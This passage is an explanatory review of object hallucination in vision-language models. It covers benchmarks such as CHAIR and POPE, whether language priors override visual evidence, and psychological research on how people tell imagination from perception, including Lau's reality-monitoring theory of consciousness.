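# Object hallucination in vision-language models: visual evidence, language priors and reality monitoring

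## What object hallucination is and how it is measured

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model names an object that is not in the image. Vision-language models are language models that also receive an image and answer in text. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A captioning system described a photograph of a plate of food as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photograph shows no fork. The researchers compared this caption with the output of two simpler models. A model given only the photograph predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only the preceding words listed "fork" first among its guesses for the last word.

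Cases like this raise two questions. The first is what causes the error. The system may have lost the information about what was on the plate before it produced the sentence, or it may have kept that information and still produced the usual wording. The second is whether the model can tell what came from the image from what it supplied itself. People make a similar judgement, which psychologists call reality monitoring, when they decide whether they locked the door or only meant to.

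Object hallucination matters most to people who cannot check the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues note that visually impaired users differ in whether they want automatic captions to be complete or correct, and for those who want correctness, an invented object is a failure.

### From image to word

A vision-language model has three main parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). In the common design, the vision encoder first divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. The aligning network, or projector, then converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with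 the tokens of the user's question, which are words or pieces of words.

The language model then passes this sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. For every position, the model computes weights over the positions it may draw on and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights. When the model is about to continue "broccoli and a", the image tokens can influence the next word through attention.

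After the last layer comes the output head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2.0 for "fork", 1.5 for "bowl" and 0.5 for "carrot". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 55%, 33% and 12%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes "fork". Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it writes "fork" about 55% of the time.

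Published scores depend on which decoding rule the testers used. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens after subtracting the scores the model gives for a corrupted copy of the image. Its baseline runs used sampling. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) sets the decoding temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

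Each chosen token helps determine the next, so a false object can change what follows it. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by rerunning a captioning system with the absent objects forbidden. The words after the error changed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, one false object led to another, as when "cat" led to "chair".

The language model has usually been trained on a very large body of text before it processes any image tokens. This gives it a language prior, which is the probability it assigns to a word from the text alone. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the strength of this prior by removing the image and giving the model sentences with a blank, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The score is the probability of the model's most probable completion divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the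 true completion. If the text alone gives "volleyball" 0.6 and the true answer, "soccer", 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A strong prior is not a fault in itself, since forks do lie beside plates and most bananas are yellow or green. It can cause errors when the image shows an exception, such as the black banana in Leng and colleagues' example.

Later sections use two tools for looking inside the model, the linear probe and the logit lens. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. For example, they might collect activations for a thousand images with a fork and a thousand without, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe works on new images, the activations contain information about whether a fork is present in an easily readable form, though the model may not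 use it. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output head to an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and shows which words score highest at that point.

### Counting false objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the oldest measure still in wide use, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two forms, the share of object mentions that are false and the share of captions that contain at least one false object. If 10 captions contain 40 object mentions, and 5 of those mentions are false and spread over 4 captions, the rate per mention is 5/40, or 12.5%, and the rate per caption is 4/10, or 40%. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form was used.

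To find false mentions automatically, the researchers used MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects and written captions. They checked only the 80 object categories that are outlined in the dataset. A list of synonyms maps words to categories ("player" counts as a person), and a separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the outlines or the human captions. Both sources are needed because people leave many visible objects out of their captions, and the outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables. The method misses invented objects outside the 80 categories, such as a candle.

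The captioning systems of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions for the standard test images. All but one of them hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object. False objects tended to appear late in the caption, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence.

Those captions were short, and the per-caption rate depends on length. If every mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with 4 mentions has an 18.5% chance of containing an error and one with 20 mentions has a 64% chance, although the model is equally reliable per mention. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied CHAIR to five vision-language models from 2023. When they asked LLaVA, a widely studied open model, for "a short caption of the image", its captions averaged 64 words and 32.7% contained a false object. When they asked for "a brief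 description of the given image", the average length rose to 91 words and the rate to 62.7%. Length explains only part of this increase, because the rate per mention also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. InstructBLIP, which answered either request in about eight words, stayed below 4% per caption.

Researchers now tend to ask models for long answers. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes it as standard practice to ask the model to describe the image in detail, with a limit of 512 new tokens. Per-caption rates measured this way are not comparable with the 2018 rates of 7.4% to 17.7%.

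### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed asking models directly about objects instead of evaluating their captions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. They took 500 MSCOCO images with more than three annotated objects each and wrote six questions per image. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version selects them at random, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate but no fork. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial one, which is good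 evidence that the errors depend on which objects usually appear together.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" for 40 of 50 present objects and for 5 of 50 absent ones. It answers 40 + 45 = 85 of 100 questions correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. Its "Yes" rate is 45%. Researchers commonly treat accuracy as a measure of hallucination. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that higher accuracy means fewer hallucinations.

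The inference can fail. For example, if a model answers "Yes" whenever an object's score passes a threshold, lowering only the threshold could add "Yes" answers for three objects that are in the image and two that are not.

| | Present objects answered "Yes" (of 50) | Absent objects answered "Yes" (of 50) | Accuracy | "Yes" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 40 | 5 | 85% | 45% |
| Lower threshold | 43 | 7 | 86% | 50% |

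A model's accuracy can rise by a point even though it has no new information about the image and now affirms seven absent objects instead of five. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, accuracy rises whenever a change adds more correct "Yes" answers than false ones. A model that is too reluctant to say "Yes" can therefore improve its score by saying it more often. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for one contrastive decoding method, which raised accuracy from 83.12% to 84.70% while false "Yes" answers rose from 8.11% to 8.91% of the questions about absent objects.

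MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, answered "Yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions of the test, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its F1 score was still 66.67. F1, the main metric that Li and colleagues chose, combines the share of present objects that the model affirms with the share of its "Yes" answers that are correct, and a model that always answers "Yes" gets a perfect score on the first measure.

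LLaVA's tendency to answer "Yes" weakens the evidence that POPE is less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. Li and colleagues tested four wordings of the POPE question on LLaVA, and its F1 scores all lay between 66.67 and 68.65, whereas CHAIR scores varied considerably across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA answered "Yes" at least 95% of the time in their main tests, and a model that answers "Yes" to almost every question will have a similar F1 score however the question is worded.

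Their check against captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned five of them. For these two models, at least, the yes-or-no answers and the free descriptions draw on much the same information.

### Later benchmarks and current rates

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches on 1,004 images chosen to be outside the models' training data. For each image, annotators listed the visible objects and some absent ones that a model would be likely to hallucinate. The model describes the image, then answers yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, what attributes they have and whether they touch. AMBER keeps CHAIR's rate per mention, but a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by saying almost nothing, so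 AMBER also measures coverage, the share of visible objects that the description includes.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of the time, mentioned a false object in 30.7% of its descriptions, compared with 23.6% for the open model Qwen-VL. But GPT-4V also covered more of the visible objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a smaller share of its mentions was false (4.6% against 5.5%). It made mistakes in more descriptions because it described more. On the questions about tempting but absent objects, GPT-4V correctly answered "No" 89.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the first LLaVA.

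CHAIR, POPE and AMBER are still widely used, as Chen and colleagues confirm, but there are now many other tests. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier benchmarks with its own. OpenCHAIR, for instance, drops the fixed list of object categories and uses a language model to judge the objects mentioned, while BEAF compares answers before and after the image is changed. All of these tests require an image, so a separate test is needed for mirages, which are confident descriptions of images that nobody supplied.

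Some of the most recent rates come from UniHall, a benchmark of 2,170 question-image pairs by Zhou and colleagues. On its questions about whether objects exist, GPT-5 hallucinated in 14% of answers, GPT-5.2 in 14.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 22%. Larger and newer models did not always have lower rates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, hallucinated in 9.5% of answers, and its successor Qwen3-VL-8B in 14%. Such reversals also occur in other categories, and Zhou and colleagues take them as a sign that better reasoning does not bring better grounding in the image. That may be right, but the measure leaves room for doubt. It counts an answer as hallucinated if the wording resembles that of an answer annotators had listed as false, or if a GPT judge rates the two as similar. It agreed with human annotators on only 74% of answers and, as the researchers point out, can also penalise models that give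 longer answers.

They then altered the images and prompts automatically to search for weak points, a technique known as fuzzing. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported that a picture contained no car, but said it did contain one after they changed the visual style and added distractions to the prompt. GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate, which includes false facts and failures to refuse, rose from 28.2% to 34.2% with fuzzing.

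Tests that use several images at once are even harder. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* reports an average accuracy of 36.1% across 29 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 63.1%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 49.1%.

We found no object hallucination score for a proprietary model released in 2026; GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from late 2025. Among open models, *ReactBench* (2026) reports results for the newer Qwen3.5 family on each question. On its eight dense counting questions, Qwen3.5-27B's hallucination rate ranges from 5.5% to 72.3%, depending on the question and how the testers ran the model. Counting objects is a different task from naming them, so these figures cannot be compared with GPT-5.2's 14.5%. Such a wide range for one model on one task is also a reason to distrust any single number given as a model's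 hallucination rate.

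## What reality monitoring theory requires

Psychologists first studied reality monitoring in memory. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only imagined. They proposed that people infer a memory's source from its qualities. According to *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019), this research found that memories of real events contain more perceptual and semantic detail than memories of imagined ones, and less information about mental work. Someone unsure whether they locked the door might recall the click of the lock, which suggests that they did, or only the thought that they ought to, which suggests that they did not.

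These cues can mislead. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) describes an experiment in which Johnson, Raye and colleagues asked people which words they had come up with themselves and which the experimenter had presented. When the researchers made a word easier to come up with, for example by giving its first letter, people were more likely to attribute it to the experimenter. Similarly, the more vividly people imagine something, the more likely they are to remember it later as real.

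### Why perception needs a monitor

Johnson and Raye describe a judgement that people make after the event. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming examine the same judgement at the moment of experience, which they call perceptual reality monitoring. A person who hallucinates mistakes something internally generated for a perception. The opposite error, mistaking a real stimulus for imagination, is called the Perky effect after the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky. In 1910 she asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it, and none of them noticed the pictures.

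Such errors are possible because imagination and perception use much of the same machinery. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why a brain might work this way. To find out whether a couch will fit through your front door, you can imagine turning it, but this only works if the imagined couch behaves like a real one. A separate imagination system could run the simulation with no risk of confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects move. Reusing the perceptual system avoids the duplication, and both brain imaging and recordings from single neurons indicate that people do reuse it. As a result, the same activity could mean either that a couch is there or that someone is imagining one.

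Strength, control and predictability could each help people tell imagery from perception, but none is reliable on its own. Imagery is usually weaker and less detailed than perception, probably because its signals start in high-level visual areas, which represent space coarsely, and travel back towards the areas where input from the eyes arrives. But some people have extremely strong imagery and still know that they are imagining. People can also change imagined things at will, such as the colour of a couch. Yet the intrusive images of post-traumatic stress disorder come without any effort and people still recognise them as internal, while attention gives people some control over what they perceive. Imagined content should be predictable because it comes from the person's own model of the world, but real objects are also predictable because they obey physics and do not pop in and out of existence.

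Even eye movements don't reliably distinguish perceived from internally generated content. When the eyes move, a real object's image shifts across the retina and the brain updates the object's position, but recent findings suggest that the brain updates internally generated content in a similar way. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude in their 2022 review that no single cue is enough to identify the source, so a higher-level process must combine several.

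### The reality threshold

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested how much signal strength alone can explain. Earlier attempts to repeat Perky's experiment had given mixed results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris attributes this partly to participants working out over many trials what the test is about and changing their answers.

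Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each person only one critical trial. Participants looked at flickering noise on their screens and imagined a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes tilted to the left or right. After each trial they rated how vivid the imagined grating had been, from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. It had the same tilt as the imagined one for some people and was perpendicular to it for others. All participants rated the vividness of their imagery again and then said whether a real grating had been on the screen.

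The researchers compared three models. In the table, X is the strength of the signal from the screen, V is the strength of the imagined signal and α is a weight. In every model, people answer "real" when the combined signal exceeds a fixed reality threshold.

| Model | Signal compared with the threshold | Effect of imagining the grating that appears | Vividness of imagery when people answer "real" |
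|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | X | None | No different |
| Perky effect | αX − V | Fewer "real" answers | Lower |
| Mixed sources | V + αX | More "real" answers | Higher |

The results fit the third model. In the final sample of 272 people, 41% of those who imagined the same grating judged it real, compared with 25% of those who imagined the perpendicular one. In the first group, people who answered "real" had rated their imagery at 3.12 on average and the others at 2.16. In a second experiment, with 339 people, no grating appeared, and those who reported one anyway again gave their imagery higher ratings than those who did not (2.8 against 2.29).

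The researchers excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt, which may have affected the gap between 41% and 25%. In the perpendicular group, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so some of the excluded people may have made the error under study by mistaking their own mental image for a real grating.

Another result is hard to explain if everyone has the same threshold. Among people who imagined the grating that appeared, those who wrongly judged it imaginary had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11). With a common threshold, stronger imagery should have pushed them towards "real". Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people with vivid imagery find it harder to set a threshold that separates the two sources. They also think the threshold depends on the situation. In 1910, when projected images were rare, Perky's participants had little reason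 to suspect that a picture was real.

When imagined and perceived signals overlap in strength, raising the threshold rejects more of both. Suppose, for illustration, that imagined signals have an average strength of 1 and perceived signals an average of 2, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, about 31% of imagined signals and 69% of perceived signals pass as real. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduces these shares to about 7% and 31%. If a person's imagery became as strong as their perception, no threshold could separate the two.

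Philosophers saw long ago that the strength of an experience is a weak test of whether it is real. The review *Imagery* recounts that David Hume thought people experience vivid appearances as real and faint ones as imaginary, and that Thomas Reid found the idea nonsensical. Jean-Paul Sartre pointed out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects. Dijkstra makes a similar point in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, writing that someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant will probably still not believe in it, because pink elephants do not exist. The judgement therefore seems to depend on expectations about the world as well as strength, which would make a likely object easier to mistake for a real one than an unlikely object.

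In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues published a brain imaging study in *Neuron* that looked for the threshold in the brain. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, 26 people lay in a scanner and looked for diagonal lines in noise while imagining lines with the same tilt or a perpendicular one. Real lines were present half the time. As in the earlier experiments, people reported lines more often when they imagined lines with the tilt they were looking for, even on trials with no real lines.

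Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a high-level visual area, predicted whether people judged the lines to be real, including when they had only imagined them. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal". Activity in the anterior insula rose with it, and the researchers propose that this region compares the signal with the threshold.

This is more direct evidence for a monitor than the online experiments, but it is a correlation in a small sample of people looking at very simple patterns. Nobody has yet shown that stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real. The monitor's location is also unsettled, since the 2022 review placed it mainly in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex. Fleming and Dijkstra's commentary on single-neuron recordings, *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, still describes the brain's solution to the problem as unknown.

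### Whether people notice the error

*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether people who mistake imagination for perception still feel unsure about it, first with 102 people and then with another 111. Participants looked for a grating in noise while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. After each answer, they rated their confidence in it.

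The researchers used two standard measures to separate how well people detect gratings from how readily they report them. If H is the share of real gratings that a person reports, and F is the share of trials without a grating on which they report one, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when a person tells gratings from noise more accurately. The criterion, c, is higher when a person is more reluctant to say "yes". For example, someone who says "yes" on 84% of trials with a grating and 16% of trials without one has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If those rates rise to 93% and 31%, d′ is still 2 but c falls to −0.5, because the person says "yes" more readily but is no better at detecting gratings.

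Imagining the same grating had this kind of effect, lowering c from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, with no significant change in d′. Participants' standard for a confident "yes" shifted together with their standard for any "yes", and in the second experiment their confidence in "yes" answers rose slightly. If they had been aware of the effect, they should have been less confident in those answers while imagining the grating. The results suggest that imagery added to the signal itself, since people who had merely become more willing to say "yes" would have had no reason to feel surer.

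Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming call their conventional tests of the confidence ratings inconclusive, so the case depends on a statistical model of where people set their standards for confidence. The model estimates an asymmetry that should be 0 if people have no insight and about 0.4 under the values the researchers chose to simulate full insight. The estimates were −0.07 and −0.14, with upper 95% limits of 0.22 and 0.15. The data therefore count against full insight, but people may still have had a little.

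When the researchers asked participants at the end of the second experiment, they said that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one, with an average answer of 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect. But their answers did not correlate with how strongly imagery had actually biased them, or with their confidence on individual trials. A correct general statement about one's own errors is therefore poor evidence that one can catch them as they happen.

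### Lau's theory of consciousness

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau based a theory of consciousness on reality monitoring in a 2019 paper, *Consciousness, Metacognition, & Perceptual Reality Monitoring*, and a 2022 book, *In Consciousness We Trust*. It is a higher-order theory, meaning that a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state in some way. In Lau's version, a mechanism evaluates activity in sensory areas and infers whether it reflects the outside world, imagination or noise. A perception is conscious when this mechanism classifies it as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment.

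Lau compares the mechanism to part of a generative adversarial network, a machine learning system made of two competing neural networks. One of them, the generator, produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and artificial samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training improves the generator at fooling the discriminator and the discriminator at spotting fakes. If real and artificial samples are equally common, the best possible estimate for a sample x is

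D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

where p(x) is the probability density of x among real samples and g(x) is its density among artificial ones. If perceived and imagined signals in the earlier example are equally common, an ideal discriminator would give a signal of strength 1.5 a 50% chance of being real and one of strength 3 a chance of 82%. The threshold of 1.5 is the point where the two sources are equally likely. Once the generator's samples match the real ones perfectly, D(x) is one half everywhere and the discriminator can only guess.

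Gershman uses the comparison to explain why people seem to see more than their eyes take in. Wallpaper at the edge of your vision looks detailed, although your eyes register it only coarsely. You may be equally sure that the wallpaper continues behind your head, but you do not experience seeing it there. Gershman proposes that the brain simulates the wallpaper in both places, and that people experience only what the discriminator accepts as real. He calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative". The comparison is also imperfect, because engineers usually discard the discriminator after training and keep the generator, whereas Lau's mechanism would have to keep working whenever a person perceives something.

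People consciously experience mental images that they know to be imaginary. This would be impossible if consciousness required a verdict of "real", but Lau's mechanism can also class activity as imagination or noise. If only activity classed as noise stays unconscious, a person can consciously experience an image as imagination.

Lucid dreams are harder to explain, because the dream continues to feel real even though the dreamer knows it is not. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who develop hallucinations as their sight deteriorates, also usually know that what they see is not there. Dijkstra and colleagues discuss two explanations for how the feeling that something is real can differ from the belief that it is. In the first, which is compatible with Lau's theory, an automatic process in higher brain regions produces the feeling and a more deliberate one produces the belief. In the second,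 the strength of sensory activity produces the feeling, and only the belief requires a monitor.

The hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome favour the second explanation, because researchers have mostly linked them to spontaneous activity in sensory areas rather than to faults in frontal areas. But sensory strength alone does not explain why weak perceptions can feel real and strong imagery can feel imaginary. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest looking for changes in the frontal monitoring system when people have hallucinations that they know to be unreal. If there were no changes, that would count against Lau's theory.

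The link between reality monitoring and metacognition, the evaluation of one's own mental processes, is also uncertain. One study found normal perceptual metacognition in patients with schizophrenia, which often involves hallucinations, but it is not a strong test because it did not report how many patients had visual hallucinations. In addition, people who confused imagination with perception were no less confident about it. Lau can reply that his mechanism works automatically and need not influence deliberate confidence ratings. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the *Neuron* study as showing that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. Lau's reply is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to test, because confidence ratings are among the main tools for measuring metacognition.

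A further objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who argues that people consciously see more than they can hold in mind or report. *Consciousness and Metacognition (II)*, a set of Sorbonne Université lecture slides that credits the theory to the philosopher Matthias Michel as well as Lau, presents this as an indirect challenge. The limited capacity of higher brain regions would be a problem if they had to represent everything a person sees to make it conscious. But a mechanism that only judges whether sensory activity is reliable would not need to copy all the detail.

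### Source and truth

Knowing where a piece of content came from is not enough to tell whether it is true. The captioning system that added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli could have drawn the word from the same expectations about text when describing a photograph that did contain a fork, and the caption would have been correct.

| | The content is true | The content is false |
|---|---|---|
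| It came from the image | The system detects a fork that is there | The system mistakes a spoon for a fork |
| It came from the prior | The system guesses "fork" from the plate, and there is one | The system guesses "fork" from the plate, and there is none |

A reality monitor would distinguish whether a model's report of an object came from visual evidence or from language priors. CHAIR and POPE only measure whether the report is correct. A model could score well on them through lucky guesses, and a model with a perfect reality monitor could still mistake a spoon for a fork.

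*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) is a widely cited checklist of indicators of consciousness in AI, derived from several scientific theories. The indicator closest to Lau's theory is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. This is related to reality monitoring, but a system could have one without the other. A camera system that flags blurred images separates reliable input from noise, although it may never generate any content of its own. A self-generated image can also be free of noise, so checking for noise would not show that the system had generated it.

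### Five requirements

The theories and experiments above suggest five requirements for a reality monitor. Combining them into one test is an inference, and some have firmer support in the literature than others.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Perceived and self-generated contents share a format | Stated by Dijkstra and colleagues as the origin of the problem |
| Some signal varies with the source | Stated by Dijkstra and colleagues, who find no single signal that is sufficient |
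| A process inside the system reads that signal | Stated by Dijkstra and colleagues and by Gershman; excluding signals that only researchers can read is an inference |
| The result affects belief or action | Stated as the purpose of monitoring; treating it as a requirement is an inference |
| For the consciousness theory only, the process works automatically at the perceptual level | Based on Lau's theory; treating it as a separate requirement is an inference |

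The first requirement follows from the example of the couch. If a system kept perceived and imagined contents in separate places, it would not need to sort them. The second requirement is a matter of degree. In the example with a threshold of 1.5, strength is a useful signal even though almost a third of imagined contents are judged real.

The third requirement rules out much evidence that might look sufficient. If a linear probe or a decoder of brain scans can tell perceived contents from imagined ones, that shows only that researchers can read the signal. The *Neuron* study goes further because it points to a second brain region that may read the signal, though it has not shown that the region does.

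Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea motivate the fourth requirement with the example of a tiger, which a person should run from if they see it but not if they only imagine it. A process that correctly classified the tiger as seen or imagined would not solve this problem unless it also influenced what the person believed or did. A separate indicator from Butlin, Long and colleagues similarly requires a system to update its beliefs in line with the results of its monitoring.

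The fifth requirement matters only for claims about consciousness. A person can work out that an experience is unreal by remembering that they took a drug, while the experience continues to feel real. This deliberate judgement about source may be accurate and useful, but Lau's theory requires a process that acts earlier, before the person has thought about the experience. A language model that correctly answers questions about which contents came from the user and which it produced could therefore meet the first four requirements without meeting the fifth.

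## The view that language priors override what the model sees

On this view, the vision encoder registers that there is no fork beside the plate, but the language model writes "fork" anyway because forks usually accompany plates. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5-13B an image of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it counted seven. It also answered "seven" when they removed the image.

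This explanation needs evidence that the model had usable information about what was in the image, and separate evidence that its expectations from text outweighed that information.

### What the encoder detects

Ren and colleagues tested the claim about information on LLaVA-1.5, whose vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for text. LLaVA uses only the image network. Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE and put them to the complete CLIP pair. They checked for each object by measuring how closely the image's vector pointed in the same direction as the vector for the caption "A photo of a [object]". This test gave the right answer for 83.01% of these questions, and the researchers conclude that the encoder can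 detect objects even when the full model fails.

However, roughly four-fifths of the failures that the researchers count as hallucinations were objects that the model missed, not objects that it hallucinated. On the 3,000 questions in this version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" for 72.8% of the objects that were present, and 92.13% of its "Yes" answers were correct. It therefore answered "No" for about 408 objects that were in the images and "Yes" for only about 93 that were not.

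The CLIP test's precision of 83.71% and recall of 98.33% imply that it found about 98% of those missed objects but correctly rejected only about 15% of the invented ones. Always answering "present" would have given a precision of about 82%. A stricter similarity threshold might have rejected more absent objects but missed some present ones. The experiment is good evidence that the encoder registers objects that LLaVA misses, but it doesn't show that the encoder registers an object's absence when LLaVA invents it, because the CLIP test made the same mistake in most of those cases.

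### Answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues then measured how much the image changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. They recorded the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the image and the question and once with the question alone, and compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ_w p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability of token w with the image and q(w) is its probability without it. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the text alone gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 50% each. If adding the image changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If it changes them only to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02.

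The average divergence was 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly. KL divergence is not symmetric, but swapping p and q gives the same pattern (0.58 and 0.28), as does the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.28 and 0.11). The image had less influence on the wrong answers. Ren and colleagues infer that language priors dominate when the model hallucinates, and designed a decoding method to suppress those priors.

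A small divergence shows that the image had little influence, but not why. For example, a model might add up its evidence in log-odds, ln [p / (1 − p)], where positive numbers favour "Yes". In both cases below, the object is absent and the model wrongly answers "Yes".

| | Log-odds from the text | Change due to the image | "Yes" without the image | "Yes" with the image | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
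| Very strong prior, clear visual evidence | +6 | −2 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| Moderate prior, weak visual evidence | +1 | −0.4 | 73% | 65% | 0.02 |

The divergence is the same in both cases, although the image supplies five times as much evidence that the object is absent in the first. A prior overrides a clear signal only in that case. In the second, a moderate prior decides the answer because the image provides so little evidence.

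In an appendix, Ren and colleagues define hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image. This definition guarantees a link between hallucination and low divergence. It also excludes errors such as mistaking a spoon for a fork, because those answers do depend on the image.

They also found that the divergence falls over the course of longer answers. On 60 open-ended questions, it dropped unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, which fits the earlier finding that false objects tend to appear late in captions. But the run without the image still receives the answer so far. Once that text describes much of the picture, the two distributions could converge even if the model were still using the image fully.

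### Objects that usually appear together

Experiments that control which object is missing give stronger evidence for a prior. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 photographs. The photographs came from the MSCOCO training set, which is commonly used to train vision-language models. When asked whether the covered object was in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "No" 49% of the time and InternVL2-8B 64.2%. The false "Yes" answers could come from the object's usual surroundings, the position and size of the patch, or a memory of the original photograph.

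Li and colleagues attribute object hallucinations mainly to associations learned in training. In one example, a model was captioning an image that contained a remote control, a bed and a person. It gave higher logits to "TV" and "laptop", neither of which was in the image, than to other absent objects that appear with remote controls less often.

To find out whether the models' internal representations reflected the change, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary images and tested them on the altered ones. A probe that had learned to infer an object from its usual surroundings should have failed. The probes were about 95% accurate or better throughout the network, while the model's own "Yes" or "No" answers were right only 80.79% of the time. The researchers conclude that the fault lies mainly in the output head.

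The gap shows that the answers did not use all the available information, but it doesn't show exactly where the fault lies. The probes averaged activations over many positions, whereas the output head reads only the last one. The information may have been elsewhere in the model without reaching the position where the answer is produced. Retraining only the output head reduced hallucination in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but this could also compensate for an earlier fault.

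The comparison of models suggests that vision matters too. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which adapts its processing to the resolution of the image, correctly rejected 66.2% of the covered objects, 17 percentage points more than LLaVA-1.5-7B. A larger language model did not reliably help. In the Qwen2-VL family, the rate of correct rejections fell from 94.2% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 64.2% for the one with 72 billion.

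Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate errors of association from ordinary failures of vision. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has two sets of 3,000 images, and each image comes with one object that is present, one absent object chosen at random and one absent object that would fit the scene. They chose the last of these by pointwise mutual information:

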